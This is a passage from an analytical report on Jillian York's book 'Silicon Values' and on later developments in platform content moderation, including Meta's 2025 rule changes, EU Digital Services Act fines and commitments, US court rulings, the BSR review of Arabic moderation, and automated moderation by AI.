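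She also denied that the ban set much of a precedent. Facebook had already removed Burmese generals and Lebanese politicians, and Amazon had stopped hosting WikiLeaks in 2010, after the State Department expressed concern. One of Twitter's critics called its removal of right-wing conspiracy accounts the biggest purge in history. York replied that about two years earlier the company had removed more than a million accounts it linked to the Islamic State, and that hardly anyone had objected.

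York told the New Statesman that human rights activists in authoritarian countries, Palestinians and sex workers had all felt the effects of deplatforming, without a right of appeal, long before Trump did. Several of the examples she gave that January don't prove the point about timing. She dates Zoom's refusal to host Palestinian speakers and Etsy's removal of a doll because its listing contained the word "Persian" to 2020, when platforms had already banned right-wing figures such as Milo Yiannopoulos and Alex Jones. The older cases in *Silicon Values*, such as YouTube's closure of Wael Abbas's account in 2007, are better evidence. They support a claim about who was affected first, but not about which side has lost more accounts, because nobody in this dispute had counted them.

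The ban also revived demands to repeal or rewrite Section 230. Many supporters expected such a change to hurt Facebook, but York, who had already warned about the effect of lawsuits on smaller competitors, told Clarke that it was more likely to entrench the largest companies. Congress had already tried a limited version in 2018 with FOSTA, which removed some of Section 230's protection to combat sex trafficking. According to York's 2019 account, the law's sweeping language led companies to censor far too much, and Facebook adopted a rule on sexual solicitation that trolls could exploit. This supports her prediction that companies facing more liability will remove more speech. It doesn't show that small companies lose ground to large ones, and York offers reasoning but no figures for that claim.

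### Who reviewed it

Most of the reviewers were journalists, librarians and bloggers. The only review in a scholarly journal appears to be Demi Starks's members-only *Book Review* in the RUSI Journal, published by a British defence and security institute. Marci Mazzarotto, who teaches digital communication at Georgian Court University, interviewed York for the New Books Network podcast. Scholars may have cited the book more often than they reviewed it, so the lack of scholarly reviews is weak evidence about its influence.

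Robert Gorwa, a scholar of platform governance, reviewed the book for the Los Angeles Review of Books, and the technology writer Wendy Grossman reviewed it for ZDNet. Only promotional extracts from the two reviews were available for this report. York's web page quotes Gorwa calling the book "an accessible introduction to content moderation", and Penguin Random House quotes Grossman's phrase "Simple, but not simplistic". These lines were chosen to sell the book, so they don't show either reviewer's overall verdict. Grossman notes in her list, *Book reviews by Wendy M. Grossman*, that ZDNet's UK edition has since closed its book review section.

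### What reviewers praised

Reviewers agreed most about York's experience. Lillington thought her conversations with activists and early employees of the platforms gave her arguments a grounding "inevitably absent from much academic work". Clarke valued the book's history of how governments, campaigners and the public each shaped the rules, often haphazardly. Jesse A. Lambertson, in Library Journal, praised the range of examples and how consistently York returns to her main point, that the companies have become gatekeepers of the internet.

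The word "inevitably" is a bit unfair to the academics, since Klonick also interviewed the people who had built the moderation systems. But Klonick mainly asked how the companies worked, while York also knew people who had lost their accounts. A less friendly LibraryThing reader complained that York has no training in objective journalism and should have written a memoir. York did take part in some of the events she describes, which is a reason to check her account against others' but hardly a reason to prefer a writer who wasn't there. The emails about the Khaled Said page make such a check possible.

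### The missing surveillance capitalism

Lillington's sharpest complaint was about the subtitle. She had expected a book about how surveillance capitalism affects free speech but found no "significant exploration" of the subject. Lambertson, however, called *Silicon Values* a worthy work on "privacy and surveillance capitalism", and the Prostasia Foundation, a US child-protection group, described it as a critique of how surveillance capitalism enables censorship by platforms. The Prostasia line is another publisher's extract and doesn't include the group's reasoning.

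York does mention surveillance capitalism. The WhatsYourTech.ca reviewer reports that York cites Zuboff and observes that technology companies were already doing big business with people's data before the pandemic. But citing Zuboff is not the same as analysing surveillance capitalism, and the reviewers who see it as central to the book don't identify an argument that makes it central.

York does argue, in the book and in interviews, that profit shapes the rules. She told Zuckerman, for example, that Facebook allows pictures of Kim Kardashian's behind and forbids other nudity because hers is "commercializable". That claim is about capitalism, but it would apply equally to a magazine that collected no data on its readers. To justify the subtitle, York would have to show that collecting data changes what companies remove or promote. The best candidate among her cases is Facebook's real-name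 rule, since real names make data about users more valuable, but she and Youmans had explained that connection in 2012. Lillington seems mostly right, since the subtitle fits the book's economic setting better than its argument.

### The late change of mind

Lillington also regretted that York waits until the end to explain her change of view. In the earlier chapters, York sometimes seems to reject any limit on speech, yet she also gives many examples of hate speech that she clearly thinks platforms should have dealt with. Lillington found this "occasionally confusing" and thought York risked weakening her argument.

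Some of the apparent contradiction goes away because York defines censorship neutrally in the first chapter, so calling a removal censorship does not condemn it. In her Guardian article she also proposes a test for both kinds of case. Platforms should have clear rules, get users' consent whenever the rules change, explain the penalties, and give people a way to correct mistakes. If they did, she writes, it would be "entirely fair" to ban her, the president or anyone else.

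This answers the complaint about Abbas and the others who lost accounts without a proper explanation, but not the one about Myanmar, where Facebook failed by leaving incitement up. A company could give every user notice and an appeal and still permit incitement, so York also needs a view about which speech is harmful enough to remove. She told Clarke that the debate badly needed more careful thought about harm, and that even the people arguing over Trump's tweets weren't asking the question properly. That criticism is fair, but it also applies to her book. If she had put the passage on reach near the beginning, readers could at least have seen which harms she had in mind.

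### Whether anyone entrusted the companies

York writes on page 228 that Silicon Valley shouldn't be the arbiter of speech, but that "we have entrusted these corporations to do just that", so they must use the responsibility wisely. The Canadian reviewer at Pixel Envy questioned the word "entrusted", because people complain constantly about what platforms remove. While he was writing, reporters found that Twitter had wrongly acted against doctors and scientists who had posted accurate information about Covid-19.

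People often give power to institutions they distrust, so complaints can show that people distrust the companies without showing that they never entrusted them with anything. York appears to mean something like this, since in the Guardian she asks why "we've decided to trust" a wealthy and unelected group with such decisions. The better objection to "entrusted" comes from her own first chapter, where she stresses that users never voted on the rules and often can't leave. If anyone entrusted the companies with this power, it was Congress, through Section 230. Most of the people affected live outside the United States and had no vote for Congress either, so "entrusted" is the wrong word for them. The word choice matters little, though, because a company that controls what billions of people can say ought to use that control carefully, however it got it.

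### More diagnosis than remedy

The LibraryThing reviewer who summarised the last chapter said the book had far more about what had gone wrong than about how to fix it, and called this common in books about technology. The Pixel Envy reviewer agreed that it was "understandably, not a book about solutions". Vanessa Baird of the New Internationalist, in an extract on York's web page, called the proposals "clear and democratic". The proposals leave most of the practical questions open, though Baird may be right that they are clear about direction.

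York had made more specific proposals in April 2019, in a list of recommendations on EFF's blog titled *Content Moderation is Broken*. She wrote that companies should define a category of speech and explain what makes it exceptional before banning it. Except in emergencies, they should notify users and let them appeal before taking a post down, and should leave the post up during any appeal. Users should be able to switch adult nudity on or off and share such settings with their communities. Smaller platforms for particular communities could be stricter, as long as people had a real choice of platforms. York also endorsed the Santa Clara Principles, a set of minimum standards for notice, appeals and public reporting that EFF had helped to write. In January 2021 she reported that most major platforms had endorsed the principles but only Reddit followed them.

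A company could adopt these remedies, or a regulator could check them. But the rule on appeals is hard to reconcile with what York came to believe about reach. If hatred can cross millions of screens in seconds, a hateful post that stays up during an appeal may do all its damage before the company decides. Her exception for emergencies could cover this, but she wanted companies to define emergencies narrowly, citing the takedowns that followed the Christchurch shooting. A wider exception would weaken the rule's protection for someone like Abbas, whose videos of police violence also looked urgent to the people reporting them.

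York wrote in 2021 that moderation is "hard at any level and impossible at scale". If she is right, procedural improvements such as an audit would make very large platforms only somewhat less bad, and the real remedy would be smaller platforms. In *Who Should Decide?* she asks the Biden administration to create the conditions for more competition, but does not say whether that means breaking companies up, blocking acquisitions or something else. The Pixel Envy reviewer reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. He thinks platform owners are right to set their own rules and worries only about the size of the platforms, so he would prefer open protocols, which are shared technical standards that let separate services exchange posts as email providers exchange mail.

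## What has happened to the book's claims since 2021

York wanted competition to weaken the people who write the rules. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, one of the largest platforms, in October 2022 and later renamed it X. The next month he restored Donald Trump's account after polling users. Twitter's previous executives had called the ban permanent, and it had lasted 22 months. York had complained that users never vote on the rules. This time they did, but only because Musk chose to hold a poll, and he was not obliged to follow the result.

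### Rules that became looser

Facebook's parent company, renamed Meta in 2021, rewrote many of its rules on 7 January 2025. Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, recorded the changes for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks the terms of online services. Meta renamed its section on hate speech "hateful conduct". It deleted the statement that such speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion", along with every mention of the offline violence that might follow. Users may now call gay people mentally ill, although Fortune (2025) notes that Meta still bans Holocaust denial and blackface. As CNN (2025) reported, Meta also dropped its ban on saying that a protected group does not or should not exist, and it closed its fact-checking network in the United States.

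Zuckerberg announced the new approach in an Instagram video. He said Meta would move moderation teams from California to Texas to counter the impression that they had a liberal bias. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* points out that Meta had always had moderators in Texas, and that Zuckerberg, not the moderators, had set the policies. This is very close to York's point about authority, since the same executive was responsible for the old rules and the new ones, and the people subject to them had no vote on either.

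The direction of the change fits *Silicon Values* less well. York's first chapter describes restrictions that multiplied as the platforms grew, and most of her cases are wrongful removals. Musk and Zuckerberg used the same power to restore an account and permit more speech. York identifies who decides but says little about what they will decide, so her theory is compatible with a change in either direction. Her description of the executives' beliefs has held up better. She had told Zuckerman that Facebook's leaders rank political expression above every other kind and don't weigh harm. In 2025 Meta justified allowing the new insults as part of "political and religious discourse" and deleted the passage about harm.

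Free-speech groups disagreed about whether this was an improvement. The US group FIRE prefers labels on disputed posts to removal, because labels add speech instead of taking it away, and it was eager to see the results of Meta's experiment. EFF condemned Meta for loosening its rules selectively, particularly to allow more speech against LGBTQ+ people, but welcomed its promises to make fewer mistakes, rely less on software to flag posts, and add staff to review appeals. EFF's distinction seems right. Correcting errors helps anyone who loses an account by mistake, but artists who run into the nudity rule, for example, gain nothing from permission to insult gay people.

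### Whether anyone can make a platform answer

York's complaint that platforms answer to nobody is weakest in the European Union. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022, requires platforms to give users reasons for removing a post and to hear their complaints. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create and pay for an independent audit every year. An elected parliament helped write the law and anyone can read it, so it passes the test York applied to German speech law. But DSA audits are narrower than the one she proposed, because auditors check whether a platform has met its legal duties, not whether it should ban nudity in the first place.

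The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the law against the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. It issued its first fine, €120 million against X, on 5 December 2025 (Pingen 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*). The Commission found that the blue checkmarks X sold deceived users about who was behind an account, that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that X had broken its duty to let researchers use public data.

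Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026) reports that on 15 July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to correct some of this. *DSA tracker #10*, from the newsletter datalawgy, quotes the details of the plan, in which X promised free access for eligible researchers and an advertising archive that no longer takes 200 seconds to respond. Researchers who can collect posts in bulk may be able to supply some of the numbers York's cases lack, but they still won't see the posts she cared about most, which are those X removed before the researchers looked.

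The Commission came closer to York's concerns in its case against Meta. In October 2025 it provisionally found that Facebook and Instagram made it too hard to report illegal content or challenge a moderation decision. Meta denied breaking the law, and The Hill quoted its spokesperson as "confident" that its existing changes were enough. On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of commitments from Meta legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026), users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Users contesting a removal or demotion will be able to explain their case in a text box and attach up to three files. Meta has four months to comply.

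Including demotion matters because York had complained in 2019 that users couldn't appeal some of the subtler penalties. The attachments matter too, because the Commission had objected that users could not send documents to prove that a Facebook page was theirs (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*). If Ali had been able to send such documents, he might have got his Tunisian news page back sooner.

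Easier reporting is a more doubtful gain. Some of York's Arab cases began with organised false complaints, and people who want to silence an opponent will also need only two clicks. Much depends on how Meta handles reports, which the commitments barely cover. They also set no deadline for restoring an account that Meta closed by mistake. Martha Dimitratou, whose organisation Repro Uncensored monitors online censorship, told Ströbele Romero that it had documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries. Account holders said their attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed. These accounts can't establish a success rate, because people who contact a campaign group are more likely than others to have failed elsewhere, but they are a reason not to assume that a legal right to complain works as a remedy.

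The Commission says closing this part of the case does not mean Meta complies with all the rules on reporting. It is still investigating the visibility of political content on Meta's platforms, among other things. The latest step, announced on 3 December in the European Commission's press release *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), concerns scam advertisements that had received billions of views in the EU. The largest fine datalawgy reports is €550 million, imposed on the Chinese shopping site AliExpress over illegal and counterfeit products. So European regulators have held the companies accountable for fraud, illegal goods and opaque design, but have only begun to do so for wrongful removals.

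### The opposite course in American law

US courts have strengthened the companies' legal position. In 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large platforms from suppressing political views. The Texas Tribune (2024) connects the Texas law to the suspension of Trump. Texas barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. Florida barred large platforms from banning political candidates and from changing their rules more than once every 30 days. The limit on rule changes addressed one of York's complaints, though she had not asked for such a law.

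In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts. The trade associations had challenged the laws as a whole, not as applied to particular services. This required the lower courts to identify everything the laws covered, possibly including direct messages and online marketplaces, and to weigh the unconstitutional applications against the constitutional ones, which neither court had done.

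Justice Kagan then explained how the First Amendment applies to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube, which had been the focus of the dispute. When the platforms choose, rank and label posts there under their own rules, they are compiling other people's speech into an expressive product, much as a newspaper does. A state may not override those choices "to advance its own vision of ideological balance", even though the platforms carry nearly everything users post.

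The Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a summary for members of Congress, notes that Justice Alito called this part of the opinion "nonbinding dicta", or remarks the decision did not need. He is right that the Court struck down neither law. Still, five justices signed the whole opinion, and a lower court that ignored their reasoning could expect them to reverse it. The decision makes the company-town analogy that York drew from *Marsh v. Alabama* even harder to defend, because it treats a platform's moderation as the owner's own speech.

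The ruling left open whether an American state may require platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts, a question that matters more for York's proposals. Florida and Texas had both required this, as EU law does. The appeals court in the Florida case thought that explaining millions of decisions a day would be too heavy a burden and might discourage moderation. The appeals court in the Texas case thought that platforms would only have to expand a complaints process they already had. The Supreme Court told both courts to reconsider, service by service, whether the requirement "unduly" burdened expression.

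Section 230, which York had defended, restricts the states as well. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, held that Section 230 overrides part of another Texas law, which would have made platforms monitor and filter what minors see. CCIA, one of the groups that had sued, explains in *Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals Reaffirms Bar on Restrictive Texas Internet Law* (2026) that the judges did not rule on the First Amendment question.

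### Company and state on the same side

York distinguishes the values of Silicon Valley's executives from those of US law. Since 2025, the executives' wishes have been harder to tell apart from the government's. CNN reported that Trump, when asked about Meta's rule changes, said they were "probably" due to threats he had made to Zuckerberg. Trump had an obvious interest in taking the credit, and Zuckerberg had given another reason, that users no longer trusted Meta to moderate without bias. Both explanations may be partly true. If the threats did matter, the president's preferences partly shaped Meta's 2025 rules for users worldwide, without any US law that a court could review.

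In Musk's case, by contrast, a government helped a company. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that on 24 September 2026 the US Justice Department said it had applied to support X's attempt to annul the €120 million fine at the EU's General Court. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to write laws protecting its citizens. Balkin's triangle of states, companies and speakers fits this dispute if it allows for several states with different aims. York's image of platforms as "a system apart" fits less well, since X now relies on one government to resist others.

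TikTok, which belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance, became one of the world's largest platforms without the American origins that York stresses. European regulators have treated it much like its American rivals. TikTok withdrew an app, TikTok Lite, from the EU in 2024 after the European Commission intervened. In October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok and Meta had both failed to give researchers adequate access to public data, according to the London law firm Slaughter and May. TikTok's rise counts against York's focus on US firms but not against her general argument about private rulers.

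The United States treated TikTok differently. In 2024 Congress ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's US business or face a ban, the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and ByteDance gave up majority ownership a year later. Justice Barrett had already written in *Moody* that foreign companies abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a platform whose foreign executives set its moderation policy might lack the protection that Facebook has. A state that can force the sale of a platform with a vast audience is clearly the stronger party, which is further evidence against the publisher's description of corporations as ranking above states.

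### Arabic, Hebrew and the review Meta paid for

York argued that the people with the least power lose the most speech, but her cases could not measure this because they had no comparison group. A review of Facebook and Instagram during the fighting between Israel and Palestinians in May 2021 provided one. Meta commissioned the review from Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy, in September 2021, after its Oversight Board, a panel it set up to rule on disputed posts, recommended an independent examination. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022) announced the results a year later.

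BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by its decisions, and studied internal data on individual moderation cases in Arabic and Hebrew, including decisions by human reviewers and software. Outsiders like York rarely get such data. BSR found that Meta had harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression by removing too much, but had also failed to remove some incitement to violence. According to SMEX, a digital-rights group in Lebanon, BSR reported that Meta's systems proactively detected possible violations at much higher rates in Arabic than in Hebrew. BSR attributed some of the excess removals to errors by software that classified Palestinian Arabic.

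The Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users* describes how a worker at an outsourcing company mistakenly put #AlAqsa on a list of blocked hashtags. Al-Aqsa is one of Islam's holiest mosques and was at the centre of the events, but an armed group on Meta's list of terrorist organisations also has "Al-Aqsa" in its name. People who searched for the hashtag could no longer find the posts. The error resembles York's Hezbollah case.

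BSR found no intentional bias in the data it reviewed, but it described several kinds of unintentional bias, in which Meta's policies combined with outside conditions to affect Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. Some of this bias came from error and some, Lawfare reports, from how Meta interpreted its legal obligations. These findings support York's claim about who is harmed, but not her harsher remarks about the sympathies of Silicon Valley's leaders.

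Meta chose and paid the reviewers, and Meta (2022) describes the review as a rapid exercise, not a full assessment of the company's effect on human rights. A higher detection rate doesn't establish a higher error rate, because detection also depends on how many posts in each language broke the rules. The finding about classifier errors is therefore better evidence of unfairness than the gap in detection. The review covers one conflict in one month, so it can't show how the treatment of Palestinians compares with that of every other group with a grievance.

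BSR made 21 recommendations. Meta agreed to carry out ten in full and four in part, and said it would study whether another six were feasible. It declined the remaining one, which was to fund public research into how platforms should interpret counterterrorism law. That refusal is telling because outsiders can't easily see what the law requires, so a company that removes too much can always say the law left it no choice. Meta (2025) published its final update on the recommendations in December 2025.

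Human Rights Watch gathered a larger set of complaints for *Meta's Broken Promises*, published in December 2023. It reviewed 1,050 removals and other restrictions on Facebook and Instagram in October and November of that year, from more than 60 countries. Of these, 1,049 involved peaceful support for Palestine and one involved a post supporting Israel. The group had asked users to send in their experiences, so the split partly reflects who responded and can't be used to estimate how often Meta wrongly removes posts of either kind. Still, the number of cases makes it hard to dismiss the problem as a handful of accidents, and they occurred after Meta had promised BSR's reforms. To find out whether the imbalance has narrowed, researchers would need to repeat BSR's comparison using Meta's internal data and publish the error rates for both languages.

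### What software can now do with context

York has softened her claim in *Silicon Values* that algorithms cannot capture human experience. She returned to the subject in July 2026 with her EFF colleague Corynne McSherry. In EFF's *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (2026), the first of their two articles, they recall that EFF asked platforms in 2020 to make their emergency use of automated moderation temporary. Companies had sent many human moderators home during the pandemic and used software to fill the gap, and they kept the software afterwards. York and McSherry now accept that companies will use AI for this work and ask what conditions should apply.

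They still think the failures of automated moderation are predictable, because software reproduces existing biases and often misses context. But they accept that it can spare moderators, who are often poorly paid, from watching horrifying material, and that AI models might become more accurate with further training. "The jury is still out", they write. This is closer to the milder view York held before *Silicon Values*.

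Their second article, *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), cites internal Meta documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. The documents indicated that software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts "77 percent of the time". This presumably means that 77 per cent of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent, since deleting 77 per cent of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic posts from the site. Even on the milder reading, it's a terrible result. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content Facebook removed, software had flagged 99 per cent before any person saw it. That figure measured how much of the work software did and didn't include the innocent posts it also removed.

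Both figures describe systems from before large language models, which can apply a written rule to a post. York's main examples in *Silicon Values* were of software that used little beyond the file itself. A language model can also read the caption, the replies and the account's earlier posts, if the company supplies them. It could often distinguish an archivist from a propagandist who had posted the same video. Neither a model nor a person could do so if both had posted the video from new accounts without explanation. York's claim that algorithms are incapable of this has therefore aged badly as a statement about what is possible.

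Whether the models platforms use are accurate enough probably depends a great deal on the language. EFF cites a 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. It found inconsistencies and errors in the labelled examples that developers use to train moderation systems in Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies had hired too few speakers of those languages. York and McSherry also point to an investigation of ChatGPT's poor output in several such languages. That is suggestive, but a model that writes a language poorly might still recognise incitement in it. Neither article gives an error rate for a current language model enforcing a platform's rules, so their warning is strongest for languages with little training data and much less certain for English.

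Among their eight recommendations, York and McSherry want companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias, particularly in conflict zones, and have people decide appeals promptly. They also ask lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even indirectly. Laws that set short deadlines for removing posts could conflict with that request, since a platform with billions of posts can hardly meet them with human reviewers alone.

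The recommendations will be easiest to test on appeals. The DSA already prohibits platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. Yet Ströbele Romero reports that wrongful account bans on Facebook and Instagram are widespread, and that Meta apparently uses automation to handle complaints as well as to make the original decisions. Dimitratou wants Meta to explain who will examine the files that users will soon be able to attach, and what part software will play. The Commission has no open case on Meta's moderation or complaints procedures, but it could open one if it turns out that no person reviews the files.
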